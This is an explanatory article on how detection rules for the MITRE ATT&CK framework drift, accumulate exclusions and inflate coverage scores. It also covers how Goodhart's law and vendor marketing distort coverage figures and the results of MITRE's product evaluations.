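### Rules change while their tags stay the same

The Illinois study looked at rules on one date, but people keep editing them. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) traced 6,859 rules from Sigma and from Splunk's public collection through about nine years of revisions, up to April 2026. Most revisions changed only descriptions, formatting or the presentation of results, but 56% of the rules had at least one change to their detection logic, the conditions that determine which records match.

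Long and Evans used the language model GPT-5 to infer the purpose of each logic change from the rule's text. In Sigma, 41% of the changes widened what a rule matched and 30% reduced false positives, while the rest did both or were unclear. Among the rules whose logic changed, 30% in Sigma and 26% in Splunk's collection switched between the two aims.

The maintainers of one Splunk rule for detecting new administrator accounts repeatedly changed its logic. The rule uses two events, the creation of an account and the addition of an account to the Administrators group. One version reported a result if either event occurred. Another required both within two hours, which would cut false positives but miss an intruder who gave administrator rights to an existing account. The maintainers replaced the first version with the second, changed it back, and tried a combination about 13 months later, but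 a heatmap would have looked the same throughout.

A different Splunk rule looks for PowerShell started by one of five Windows programs. In October 2022 it had tags for six techniques, including Scheduled Task/Job (T1053). According to Long and Evans, nobody changed its logic for ten quarters. Then a maintainer excluded a folder belonging to a Microsoft software deployment tool to stop a recurring false positive. A revision in early 2026 excluded, among other things, PowerShell started by the Windows Task Scheduler service. If the T1053 tag remains, the rule still counts as coverage of scheduled tasks, although it probably no longer matches an obvious way of using them.

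In 216 Sigma rules, maintainers changed the logic and then restored the previous structure in the next revision, after a median of 114.5 hours (just under five days). That median includes only changes that somebody reversed, so it doesn't show how quickly maintainers correct mistakes in general.

### Exclusions accumulate

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) looked at what happens to the rest. An exclusion is a condition under which a rule does not raise an alert, like the last two conditions in the Carbon Black rule for log clearing. SOCs need exclusions to keep the number of alerts manageable. The paper cites measurements from one SOC that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, corresponded to real attacks.

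The authors used Long and Evans's data on Sigma, which contain 8,234 changes to detection logic over nine years. For the versions before and after each change, they counted the separate exclusion conditions ($E_p$), the individual values in those conditions ($E_v$) and the conditions that select suspicious activity ($S_p$). They counted a change as an added exclusion if

$$\bigl(\Delta E_p > 0 \;\text{ or }\; (\Delta E_p = 0 \text{ and } \Delta E_v > 0)\bigr) \;\text{ and }\; \Delta S_p \le 0$$

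where $\Delta$ means the increase from one version to the next. The last part leaves out changes that also added something new to look for.

Counting values is necessary because a maintainer can extend a list without adding a condition. In November 2021, a Sigma maintainer added one line to a rule for programs that access the memory of LSASS, the Windows login process. The line contained the path of `taskhostw.exe`, a standard Windows program, so the rule stopped raising alerts when that program accessed LSASS, but the number of conditions stayed the same. Such additions made up 31% of the total, and comparing the rules' structure would miss them.

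Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 were narrower at the end of the period than at the start, and 37 were wider. Only about one Sigma rule in five had an exclusion at the end of the period.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 86.7% of exclusions remain in force after three years. They used the Kaplan–Meier method from survival analysis, which can include exclusions that were still in place when the data ended. Of the exclusions that maintainers did remove, 76% were removed in the first year.

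One author checked a sample of 120 changes by hand. They could not judge 27 from the text alone, but confirmed 83% of the added exclusions among the rest. If that rate holds for the full data, about 1,360 of the 1,642 added exclusions are genuine, which would still be more than four for every withdrawal. The test also makes errors in the other direction. If a maintainer replaces two named programs with a whole folder, the test counts a withdrawal even though the exclusion has become broader.

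### Why the cell stays green

Adding an exclusion doesn't change a rule's tag, so the rule can match less and less without any effect on the heatmap.

For example, one Sigma rule raises an alert when a program loads a component of Volume Shadow Copy, a Windows feature used for backups. Backup software does this routinely, and ransomware does it just before encrypting files. Maintainers added 27 exclusions to the rule, of which 24 were still there in April 2026 and the other three had changed only in spelling.

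At first each exclusion named a particular program. In October 2022 the maintainers excluded whole folders, including Program Files, where Windows normally installs applications. An intruder needs elevated privileges to put a program there, so the exclusion helps only intruders who have them. A comment in the rule tells users to replace the folder with the exact applications that need an exception. Three and a half years later the folder was still in the public version, so any organization that copied the rule without following the comment has the same gap.

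Testing a new rule won't reveal this sort of change, because the median rule was 492 days old when it gained an exclusion.

Narrowing a rule matters most when no other rule covers the technique. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that 84 of the 329 techniques covered in their data had only one rule. The total evidently includes sub-techniques, since the current Enterprise grid has only 227 techniques. The data also seems to include only rules whose logic had changed at least once. If so, some of the 84 may have another rule whose logic never changed.

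The researchers found no sign that maintainers reconsider exclusions sooner when a rule is the only coverage for a technique. Of 71 exclusions on such rules, 63 (89%) were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) on other rules. How long exclusions lasted did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.49). The researchers infer that maintainers don't take the consequences for coverage into account. This is stronger than the data allow, because the smaller group had only eight removals and the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

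Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because they prevent the alerts that would have led somebody to review them. This fits the timing of the removals, but the researchers did not measure it. Many exclusions may last simply because the excluded software is still running and the exclusion is still correct. Rule text doesn't show what software an organization uses, so it can't establish which explanation is right.

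The text of an exclusion shows how much privilege an attacker would need to benefit from it. Of 5,336 file paths in the exclusions, 64% required no special privileges. The researchers recommend starting a review with the 12% that are both broad and open to an unprivileged attacker. They would leave alone the 18% that name a specific file in a protected location.

Public rules also have gaps that exclusions don't cause. Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023) found in *You Cannot Escape Me* that attackers could fully evade 38% and partly evade another 7% of 292 Sigma rules for Windows, as the rules stood in February 2021.

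### How Sigma checks its rules

Commercial vendors draw on public rules, so Sigma's quality control also affects people who have never used Sigma. In *Credible Threat Detection?*, Virkud, Wang and Bates (2026) studied how Sigma's contributors develop and vet rules. They found that contributors continually revise the rules, especially to reduce false positives that users have reported. This resembles the exchange of feedback that the earlier Illinois study called for.

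Such feedback is likely to favor exclusions, because users can report false alerts but may never learn that a rule missed an intruder. Virkud, Wang and Bates also found that rule evaluation was informal and that some contributions came from inexperienced people. They observed anecdotally that community changes could make commercial rules easier to evade.

Rules that had moved between Sigma and commercial products, in either direction, had diverged, so two products can start with the same rule and end up detecting different things. The researchers recommend more systematic and automated checks, and built a tool to identify duplicate submissions.

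### From rule text to a working defense

The Illinois study of 2022 data covered only rules the researchers could read. The rules in most leading endpoint products are secret, and network monitoring rules rarely had ATT&CK tags. The two studies of revisions cover public collections, which organizations can change. A company might switch off half of Sigma, write its own rules and add exclusions that researchers won't see. Since August 2024, Sigma has also allowed separate filter files that apply exclusions to many rules at once, and the count of 1,642 may not include these.

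A rule can also fail without anybody narrowing it. *Schrödinger's Detection*, a 2026 fwd:cloudsec talk, describes a Sigma rule for detecting attackers who gain higher privileges in Amazon's cloud. The rule ran in a live SIEM for nine months without raising an alert because it referred to a log field that doesn't exist. The speakers checked more than 2,000 public cloud rules from Sigma and Elastic and found significant defects in one in three.

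None of these studies measures breaches, so they cannot show whether Carbon Black's customers, at 55%, suffered fewer successful attacks than Elastic's, at 48%, or whether an intruder has ever exploited one of Sigma's exclusions. Long and Evans call for research that links each revision of a rule to the alerts it produced in real SOCs and to analysts' conclusions about them, information that public rule collections do not contain.

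## Why does the score lose its meaning when people are rewarded for raising it?

The faults that researchers found in detection rules would exist even if nobody cared about the coverage score. Goodhart's law describes a separate problem, which is that the score loses meaning when people are rewarded for raising it.

Goodhart's law began as a remark about central banking. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply to try to control inflation. Each country tended to choose, from several measures of the money supply, the one that had had the most stable relationship with national income, and therefore with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart, in an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), recalls that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that countries had chosen as targets.

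At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart remarked that any pattern of this kind "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, says Goodhart's paper on British monetary management was the first to refer to the law. Goodhart meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and never expected people to use it seriously.

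Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote this version in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about audits of British universities. According to FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, Strathern was discussing exam performance. If a university expects nearly every student to get a good grade, the grade no longer shows which students are good.

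The two versions suggest different ways for a coverage score to fail. It could stop predicting whether a team will notice intruders, or it could stop separating good teams from bad ones because they all score highly. Goodhart also points out that authorities who set a target want to show they have met it, so they may tolerate known manipulation. A security manager who has promised the board 90% coverage has a similar reason not to check how the last few techniques were marked as covered.

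### Choosing the highest score

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In its model, a "regulator" cares about a goal, $G$, but can act only on a metric, $M$. For a coverage heatmap, the regulator could be a manager or a buyer, $G$ could be the ability to reveal real intruders, and $M$ could be the coverage score. A Goodhart effect occurs when pressure on $M$ destroys its statistical relationship with $G$.

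In the regressional variant, the metric equals the goal plus random error:

$$M = G + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

The option with the highest $M$ tends to have a high $G$, but also a large error in its favor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest player available is unlikely to be the best.

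With coverage, some of the error comes from inconsistent tags. For illustration, let $G$ be the score that a product would get if one careful analyst tagged every vendor's rules. Suppose $G$ is normally distributed across products, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 6 points, and the vendors' own tagging adds an independent error that averages zero and also has a standard deviation of 6 points. The best estimate of a product's $G$ is then

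$$E[G \mid M] = 50 + \frac{6^2}{6^2 + 6^2}\,(M - 50)$$

A buyer who chooses a product with an advertised score of 62% should therefore expect 56%.

*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. In practice, a buyer wouldn't know how large the tagging error was, and the error might not be random, since a vendor that tags one rule generously probably tags the rest that way too.

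The regressional variant of Goodhart's law can occur without rewards or dishonesty, as long as a buyer picks the product with the highest score. The score still has some value, because products with higher scores are better on average, so this variant doesn't explain well why a score would lose all meaning.

Larger errors can make a score less meaningful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the law is very weak when the error is normally distributed. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are fairly common, the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so this result doesn't apply directly, but a few large errors could have a similar effect. If 95 teams score between 40% and 70% with honest work and five others reach 99% by adding worthless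 rules, the five highest scores are the least meaningful.

### Getting close to 100%

In the extremal variant, pressure to raise the metric moves it into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that underreports wind speed once the wind exceeds its design limits, so a formula for predicting damage from its readings would work in ordinary weather but fail in a storm.

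Virkud and colleagues judged that 21 of the 191 techniques in the 2022 catalog had no effective detection method. A vendor with a useful rule for each of the other 170 would score 89% for coverage, and could raise that score only by writing rules that don't work.

An article from WWT, an American technology services company, describes a customer who may have done this. The customer proudly told the writer that their ATT&CK coverage had been only 70% the year before, and added, "This year, we are pushing above 99%". If they were counting techniques in the current catalog, they would have turned about 66 more cells green and left only two red.

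The writer suspected that such a customer was "chasing a number". The article's example is the sub-techniques of T1593, in which an attacker researches a target on public websites. A company that tried to detect this would have to investigate everyone who looked at an employee's LinkedIn profile, and the writer strongly doubts that anyone could do it effectively.

The suspicion is reasonable, but the story is an anecdote about one unnamed customer. WWT does not report which rules the customer added, whether they removed techniques from their list, or whether they got better or worse at detecting intruders. The customer may have written dozens of good rules and only a few bad ones.

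The match with the extremal variant of Goodhart's law is also imperfect. A high score is suspicious because teams usually leave hard-to-detect techniques until last. But a team could just as easily start with worthless rules and have a meaningless score of 30%, while another could reach 100% without writing any bad rules by leaving out techniques that don't apply to it.

### Adding tags that add no protection

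The causal variant of Goodhart's law occurs when the regulator's action breaks the link between the metric and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe several forms, the simplest of which is metric manipulation. If a teacher changes students' grades, the students learn nothing more, and the grades become a worse measure of what they know.

Adding a second technique tag to an existing detection rule can also raise the score. If no other rule has that tag, another cell turns green, even though the rule matches the same records as before.

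This could happen even if coverage had once been a good guide to detection. When nobody is watching the scores, teams with more skilled analysts probably write better rules and tag them more thoroughly. Coverage and detection would then rise together because both depend on skill. A manager who noticed the correlation and ordered everyone to fill in more tags would raise coverage without making anyone more skilled.

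A detection rule that receives no telemetry can also turn a cell green without adding protection. SANS describes a client that had never forwarded the logs from the affected systems. This can happen without anyone cheating, but a team with a target to meet has less reason to check that the data is arriving.

This match is imperfect because an extra tag may be correct. Elastic and Splunk tagged nearly identical `nslookup` rules with different techniques, and both choices were defensible. A team that used both tags would raise its score and also give its analysts more information. The extra tag becomes a problem when a manager counts the new green cell as new protection.

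### Gaming by vendors and evasion by attackers

The adversarial variant involves someone else with goals of their own. Its best-known form is the cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly untrue. British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. In the paper's notation, an incentive changes the agent's goal as follows:

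$$G_{\text{agent, after}} = G_{\text{agent, before}} + M_{\text{regulator}}$$

The agent still wants whatever they wanted before, but now also wants a high score. A detection engineer with a coverage bonus still wants to finish work on time, so the easiest rule that turns a cell green becomes more attractive than a difficult rule that doesn't. An analyst who adds needless tags to satisfy a manager is another example. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same distinction for the teacher, who is an example of the causal variant only if the teacher is also the regulator.

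People can game other security metrics in the same way. Rapid7 (2022), a security company, warns that analysts can easily lower their average time to close an alert by closing false positives quickly, even if serious alerts take as long as ever. WWT expects engineers to produce more rules if managers judge them only on the number of rules, and doubts that the extra rules would be valuable. Both claims are practitioners' opinions about what people would do.

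Vendors fit the adversarial variant well, since they write and tag the rules and a high score helps them sell their products. Attackers fit it less well because they generally can't see a company's heatmap and have no interest in its score. They want to avoid the rules, and would try to even if heatmaps didn't exist. They can read the public rules in collections such as Sigma, and may be able to test their tools against a commercial product. The score helps them only indirectly, by encouraging defenders to write one rule for each technique and then move on to the next.

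### Ten rules and ten techniques

Suppose a catalog contains ten techniques, each with five implementations, and a team can write at most ten rules. Each rule catches one implementation every time and never raises a false alarm.

The team could spread its rules out, with one for each technique. Its coverage score would be 100%. Now suppose that an intrusion takes three steps with three different techniques, and that the intruder chooses each implementation at random, independently of the others. The intruder has a four in five chance of escaping notice at each step, so the chance of catching them at least once is

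$$1 - \left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^3 = 0.488$$

or about 49%. An intruder who knows which implementations the rules catch can choose others and escape every time.

Alternatively, the team could give all ten rules to two techniques and cover both completely, for a score of 20%. If 80% of intrusions have to use at least one of these techniques, the team catches that 80%. Knowing the rules doesn't help those intruders, because the rules cover every implementation of both techniques.

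More generally, let $p$ be the share of intrusions that pass through either of the two techniques, $q$ the chance that a rule in the spread-out plan catches a given step, and $n$ the number of steps. The concentrated plan catches more intrusions when

$$p > 1 - (1-q)^n$$

The better plan therefore depends on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Ten techniques, one rule each (score 100%) | Two techniques, five rules each (score 20%) |
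|---|---|---|
| Three steps, random implementations, 80% of intrusions need one of the two techniques | 49% | 80% |
| Same, but intruders avoid covered implementations | 0% | 80% |
| Same as the first row, but only 30% need one of the two | 49% | 30% |
| Same as the first row, but with eight steps | 83% | 80% |
| Same as the first row, but each rule catches the implementation that intruders choose half the time | 88% | 80% |
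| Same as the first row, but one toolkit determines all three steps, so the rules catch all or none | 20% | 80% |

The figure of 80% is an assumption, though it's plausible that some techniques matter much more than others. Baker argues in Security Boulevard that some are important whatever technology a company uses. The concentrated plan doesn't depend on finding them. If each intrusion uses three of the ten techniques at random, 53% of intrusions will include at least one of any chosen pair, which is slightly better than 49%. The ranking reverses if the team concentrates on techniques that few intruders need.

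The fifth row is the best argument for spreading rules out. Intruders often reuse popular tools, and a team would naturally write its first rule for the most common implementation. With three steps, the spread-out plan does better if its rules catch more than about 42% of uses. But if a tenth of intruders learn to avoid the covered implementations, the spread-out plan's result falls from 88% to 79%, and the concentrated plan is ahead again.

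The concentrated plan relies on a fragile assumption too, that the team knows every implementation. If someone invents a sixth, an intruder can use a "fully covered" technique unnoticed. The 80% also depends on intruders having no alternative to the two techniques. If they use them only out of habit, those who learn about the rules will switch. And the example treats every catch as equally useful, although an alert at the last step may come too late.

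A team paid a bonus for coverage will spread its rules across techniques whichever row of the table is true, because the first rule for a technique adds ten percentage points to its score and a second adds none. Under the assumptions in the first row, switching from the concentrated plan to the spread-out one would raise the team's score from 20% to 100% but lower the share of intrusions it catches from 80% to 49%.

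### Who wants a high score?

Buyers add to the pressure to raise the score when they choose products by their advertised coverage, but not every tender rewards a high score. In one, Alaska Railroad required a product that could identify gaps in coverage against one or more frameworks, such as ATT&CK. This rewards a vendor for showing customers their gaps rather than for reporting a high percentage.

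Taskade, which sells software for organizing work, offers a template for comparing security vendors that includes each one's ATT&CK technique coverage and confidence in the detections. The template's existence doesn't show that any buyer has used it. Cynet, a security vendor with an obvious interest in which questions buyers ask, offers a template too, on a page that advertises its own 100% result in MITRE's 2025 product tests.

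Managers want a number they can report. *Measuring Detection Coverage with MITRE ATT&CK*, by the security company ReliaQuest, describes coverage as a key metric that many of its customers rely on, and presents such metrics as a way to measure progress and communicate it within an organization. Google Cloud's product guide *Monitor threat coverage (MITRE)* gives analysts the goal of improving security "by expanding detection rule coverage", though it sensibly directs them to areas where they already have the necessary data. Forrester objects to using checkboxes for business justification, as people often do, but not to all checkboxes.

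The software company ServiceNow goes further and interprets the percentage as a success rate. ServiceNow's *Technique mitigation coverage definitions*, which it updated in March 2026, divides coverage into bands with names and colors:

| Coverage | Name of band | Share of scenarios in which defenses can prevent an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | None |
| 1–20% | Poor | 0–20% |
| 21–40% | Fair | 21–40% |
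| 41–60% | Good | 41–60% |
| 61–80% | Very Good | 61–80% |
| 81–100% | Excellent | 81–100% |

ServiceNow was already using the same wording in February 2024. The bands concern mitigations, which block techniques, so they don't apply directly to a score based on detection rules. But they encourage the same mistake of reading coverage as the share of attacks prevented. The two would be equal only under special conditions, for instance if all scenarios were equally common, each control blocked its own equal share of them, and every control worked. In the ten-rule example, a manager who read the detection score this way would see 100% and expect to catch nearly every intruder, when the true figure could be 49% or zero.

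ServiceNow also describes attacks as less likely when coverage is higher, but a company's defenses affect whether an attack succeeds much more than whether anyone attempts it. The names of the bands give people another reason to raise the score, because moving from 80% to 81% changes the rating from "Very Good" to "Excellent". A manager may want that extra point even if the rule or control that adds it does nothing.

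Auditors have a practical reason to count rules, since they can read a list of them in an afternoon but can't observe intrusions that nobody noticed. Strathern saw something similar in British universities, where audits focused less on students' education than on the institution's provision for it. It is unclear how often auditors demand a particular ATT&CK coverage percentage.

Insurers could put a lot of pressure on companies to raise their scores. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, points to surveys and case studies indicating that underwriting improves policyholders' security practices. For now, insurers seem more interested in other measures than in the score. Resilience's *Aligning security investment to achieve favorable insurance terms* emphasizes multi-factor authentication (requiring more than a password to log in), tested backups, and "EDR coverage" (EDR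 is endpoint detection and response software). Coverage here means how widely a company has deployed the software across its systems, not how many techniques it detects.

There are signs that this could change. WWT's *Cyber Insurance* claims that organizations get better terms if they can demonstrate, among other things, "threat-informed defense", which means planning defenses around what attackers are known to do. It gives no data on the savings. Cymulate sells attack-simulation software and security scores based on testing and monitoring a customer's defenses. It proposes that insurers make cover conditional on keeping a score within a set bracket, or adjust premiums according to the score. If an insurer did the same with a score based on tags, an update to the catalog could endanger a company's policy even if the company had kept every one of its rules.

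### What people have documented

Researchers have documented gaming in other fields. ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* summarizes a study by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood of targets in English hospitals, such as seeing emergency patients within four hours. Hospitals brought in extra staff and canceled operations while officials were measuring performance. They also kept patients waiting in ambulances until staff could meet the four-hour target, and relabeled trolleys in hallways as beds. WWT cites a study that found scheduled flight times had grown by 8% over 21 years, largely because airlines padded their timetables to improve their punctuality figures.

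There is much less evidence for ATT&CK coverage. Researchers have documented inconsistent tags, low-risk rules that raise the score, and rules that maintainers narrowed without changing the tags. These make the score easy to game, but they also have innocent explanations. The claim that rewards lead teams to write worse rules rests on accounts like WWT's and on reasoning about incentives.

The gaps that commercial vendors left in 2022 suggest that they weren't inflating their scores, since adding tags would have taken almost no effort. Either the reward for a higher score was small, or something else held the vendors back, such as customers' complaints about false positives. Vendors have been more eager to advertise perfect scores from MITRE's product tests, and Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals* is subtitled "Getting 100% Coverage Is Not As Great As Your Vendor Says It Is".

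## What happened when vendors were tested on announced attackers?

The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations measure what a product does during an attack, which a coverage score does not. A vendor installs its product on a test network, then MITRE attacks the network and publishes what the product showed. Vendors have advertised their results since the early rounds, so the evaluations show how commercial pressure affects a better measure than the heatmap.

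### How a round works

Vendors take part voluntarily. For each round of the main Enterprise series, MITRE chooses one or more real attacker groups. According to Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, MITRE's staff study public reports and malware samples from a group, build tools that behave like the group's own, and carry out a complete intrusion on a network they have set up. They also decide in advance what a product should detect.

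Vendors learn the theme months ahead. MITRE (2024) announced in January 2024 that the next round would cover ransomware and North Korean attacks on Macs, and it published the results that December. Lex Crumpton, the technical lead, explained in an interview summarized by MITRE that vendors get a document setting out the scope and possible techniques, but don't know which ones MITRE will use. They can still read everything published about the announced attackers and prepare for them. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) calls the evaluations "a kind of open-book test", which slightly overstates how much vendors know in advance.

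In the detection test, the attack runs from start to finish without interference. MITRE divides it into steps and substeps, links each substep to an ATT&CK technique, and classifies what the product showed. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, list these categories for the 2022 round:

| Category | What the product showed for the substep |
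|---|---|
| None | No data, although the product had a sensor on the machine |
| Telemetry | A record of the event, with no sign that it was malicious |
| General | A warning that the event was malicious, but not why or how the attacker did it |
| Tactic | A warning that also gave the attacker's goal |
| Technique | A warning that gave both the goal and the method |

MITRE also notes when a detection arrived late or appeared only after the vendor had changed the product's settings. According to CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*, vendors in the 2024 round had a day after the detection test to make such changes, for example by adding detection rules. MITRE then ran a separate protection test, in which products could block the attack.

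Two percentages come out of the detection test:

$$\text{visibility} = \frac{\text{substeps with telemetry or better}}{\text{all substeps}}, \qquad \text{analytic coverage} = \frac{\text{substeps with a warning}}{\text{all substeps}}$$

MITRE doesn't combine the results or rank the vendors. MITRE Engenuity, the MITRE foundation that used to run the tests, said in *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* that readers would find no "scores, rankings, or ratings". That is reasonable, since the best product depends on the customer, but it lets vendors choose which percentage to advertise.

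### How several vendors came first

CrowdStrike, a large EDR vendor, advertised 100% detection across all 20 steps of the 2020 round. Shen and colleagues checked this against MITRE's data. The 20 steps contained 174 substeps. CrowdStrike's product recorded 152 of them, a visibility of 87%, but raised alarms for only 64, or 37% of all substeps.

Detecting one substep can be enough to count the whole step as detected. The 2023 round, which emulated the Russian group Turla, had 19 steps and 143 substeps. A product that detected a single substep in each step could claim 100% detection with only 13% visibility, the share of substeps detected. Cynet's *Seeing Through the Vendor Spin* notes that complete visibility guarantees complete detection, but that a 100% detection score doesn't show how much visibility a product has.

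In 2022, SentinelOne reported detections for 108 of 109 substeps, which Techzine describes as 99% analytic coverage that no other vendor matched. But TechSpective (2022) said Cybereason had achieved the best results in the evaluations' history. The article first criticized vendors who "contort and spin" the data to appear to have won, and ended by inviting readers to a Cybereason webinar about the results.

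Even more vendors claimed success in 2023. Palo Alto Networks' *ONLY Cortex Delivers 100% Protection and Detection in MITRE Engenuity* (2023) complained that every vendor was "claiming 100% of everything", then claimed that Palo Alto Networks was the only one with 100% for both protection and analytic coverage. Cynet also advertised 100% analytic coverage, with a warning for each of the 143 substeps and no changes to its settings. Both claims could be true, because Palo Alto Networks was counting only vendors that had also blocked every attack in the protection test.

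According to Techzine, CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100%, by treating telemetry as sufficient. Cigna (2023), a marketing executive at Cybereason, accused other vendors of cherry-picking and claimed "perfect results in nearly every aspect" for Cybereason. Sophos (2023) was more restrained, reporting 141 of 143 substeps visible and 140 with a warning, and telling readers that there was no single way to interpret the results.

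These claims made the advertised percentages almost useless for choosing between the top vendors, but the underlying test still separated products. Techzine gives an average detection score of 75% for 2022 and 73% for 2023. A buyer who applied one counting rule to MITRE's own data for every vendor could learn a lot.

### What the raw results show beyond coverage

Shen and colleagues did this for the first four rounds, which ran from 2018 to 2022 and produced about 16,400 detection results. They argue that the percentages leave out whether a product could connect the steps of an attack, how much it explained, and how much help it needed.

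They drew the 2022 attacks as graphs to study how the steps were connected. Each node was an attack step, and a line joined two steps if the first had started the program that carried out the second, or had written a file that the second read. The graphs show that some substeps matter more than others. In one attack, a Windows program called `rundll32.exe` loaded a malicious file that carried out the later steps. A product that missed this loading step would have trouble connecting the later steps to the beginning of the attack. Missing a different file, loaded by Microsoft Word, would have left the steps connected. MITRE's percentages count each of these misses as one substep.

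The 2022 attacks involved six machines, so a product that detected all the important links should have produced six connected pieces, or five if it didn't support Linux. Of the 30 products, 25 produced no more pieces than expected. Rapid7's produced 13, so its record of the attacks was fragmented.

Some products connected steps of an attack but did not block it promptly. In one protection test, Word downloaded and ran two malicious files, which the researchers considered clear evidence of an attack. Nineteen of the 22 products in the test had blocked the attack by then. The other three blocked it later or not at all, though they had recorded connected steps for the same attack in the detection test.

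Products had more trouble blocking attacks when MITRE separated the steps. Four of the protection tests used parts of a single attack chain from the detection test. In one of them, the attacker only copied system information from the disk and the Windows Registry. Only 12 of 22 products blocked it, compared with 21 of 22 for two of the fuller attacks. Shen and colleagues conclude that products need to connect steps to defend well. This supports Forrester's objection to judging actions one at a time, although the isolated steps were also stealthier, which may account for part of the drop.

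To measure how much a product explained, the researchers gave each detection a weight from 1 for telemetry to 4 for technique:

$$C = \frac{4D_{\text{technique}} + 3D_{\text{tactic}} + 2D_{\text{general}} + D_{\text{telemetry}}}{4D_{\text{visible}}}$$

Each $D$ is a number of substeps. If two products warn about all 100 substeps of an attack, but one gives only general warnings while the other always names the technique, both have an analytic coverage of 100%, but the first has a confidence score of 50% and the second 100%. The researchers chose the weights by intuition. The formula also ignores substeps that a product missed completely, so a high score is impressive only alongside high visibility.

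They also calculated a quality score, the share of visible substeps that a product detected without a delay or a change of settings. In the 2020 round, some products, including SentinelOne's, were close to perfect, while OpenText's and Deep Instinct's scored around 60%. A buyer who looked only at visibility would not know that about two-fifths of OpenText's and Deep Instinct's detections came late or needed a change of settings during the test.

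Shen and colleagues also found strong evidence against treating a technique as a unit of coverage. Every product in the 2020 round could see Archive Collected Data, in which an attacker packs up stolen files, but in 2022 only one product in 30 could. MITRE had used different procedures to test the technique in the two rounds, and success against the old one did not carry over to the new one. Average visibility was about 80% in both rounds, so the drop was not due to the products becoming worse.

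MITRE had not published any data on false positives, so the analysis could not cover them. A vendor could therefore improve its results in these rounds by setting its product to raise an alert about almost everything.

### Noise and alert counts in 2024

MITRE tried to close this gap in the next round. MITRE Engenuity (2024) announced that it would mix harmless background activity in with the attack and report false-positive rates. It also removed telemetry as a detection category, so vendors would no longer get credit for silently recording a substep. In *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* (2024), Forrester welcomed another new measure, the number of alerts in each scenario, because some vendors had previously issued thousands.

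Some of the activity in this round was as ambiguous as running `ipconfig.exe`. According to Forrester, MITRE generated some of the harmless noise with AppleScript, a Mac scripting language that has its own ATT&CK entry. The round also tested Unix shells, which both attackers and administrators use.

Some products seem to have raised alerts whether or not the activity was malicious. William Booth, who managed the evaluations, told CyberScoop that some vendors had 100% detection but a false-positive rate of 90%. Forrester later reported that one vendor had produced more than a million alerts across three scenarios. One vendor had more than 5,000 alerts of high or critical severity, while others had fewer than 10.

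Forrester also estimated the cost of sending these alerts to a SIEM if the LockBit ransomware hit 10,000 machines. It ranged from less than a cent with some products to $471 with the noisiest. Even $471 is little money for an attack of this size, but at Forrester's assumed price of $0.30 per gigabyte and one kilobyte per alert, it corresponds to about 157,000 alerts per machine, more than any SOC could read.

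Techzine argues that the changes backfired. It reports that vendors chose settings to match MITRE's criteria rather than settings customers could tolerate, and that some turned all kinds of noise into alerts. Removing the telemetry category may have encouraged this, since a vendor unsure about a substep now had to raise an alert or get no credit. Forrester argues that the noise made such settings harder to get away with. The published counts support Forrester to some extent, because buyers could now see which products had achieved high detection by overwhelming the analyst, but vendors could still advertise the detection percentage alone.

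Brook Chelmo, a marketing director at the security company Exabeam, calls a product tuned for the test "MITRE Mode". In *Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK® Evals*, Chelmo (2026) also alleges that many vendors in the 2023 round had added a leaked version of MITRE's testing tool to the threats their products recognized. If so, those products could have detected the tool without being better at detecting Turla. This would be a clear case of the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, but Chelmo gives no evidence for the allegation. The retest day is less suspicious because MITRE permits changes to settings and marks the detections that depend on them, so a buyer can exclude those detections.

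### Harmless activity in 2025

The 2025 round emulated Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for tricking its way into companies' cloud services, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group. MITRE (2025) included attacks on cloud infrastructure for the first time, as well as reconnaissance, the gathering of information before an intrusion. It also gave more weight to blocking attacks and to alerts that analysts could act on.

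Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* (2025) describes seven protection tests. One contained only harmless actions, so blocking any of them was a mistake. Products from three vendors, Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos, made that mistake. Sophos (2025) could still advertise "100% detection coverage" in the same round because blocking legitimate work doesn't lower the detection percentage.

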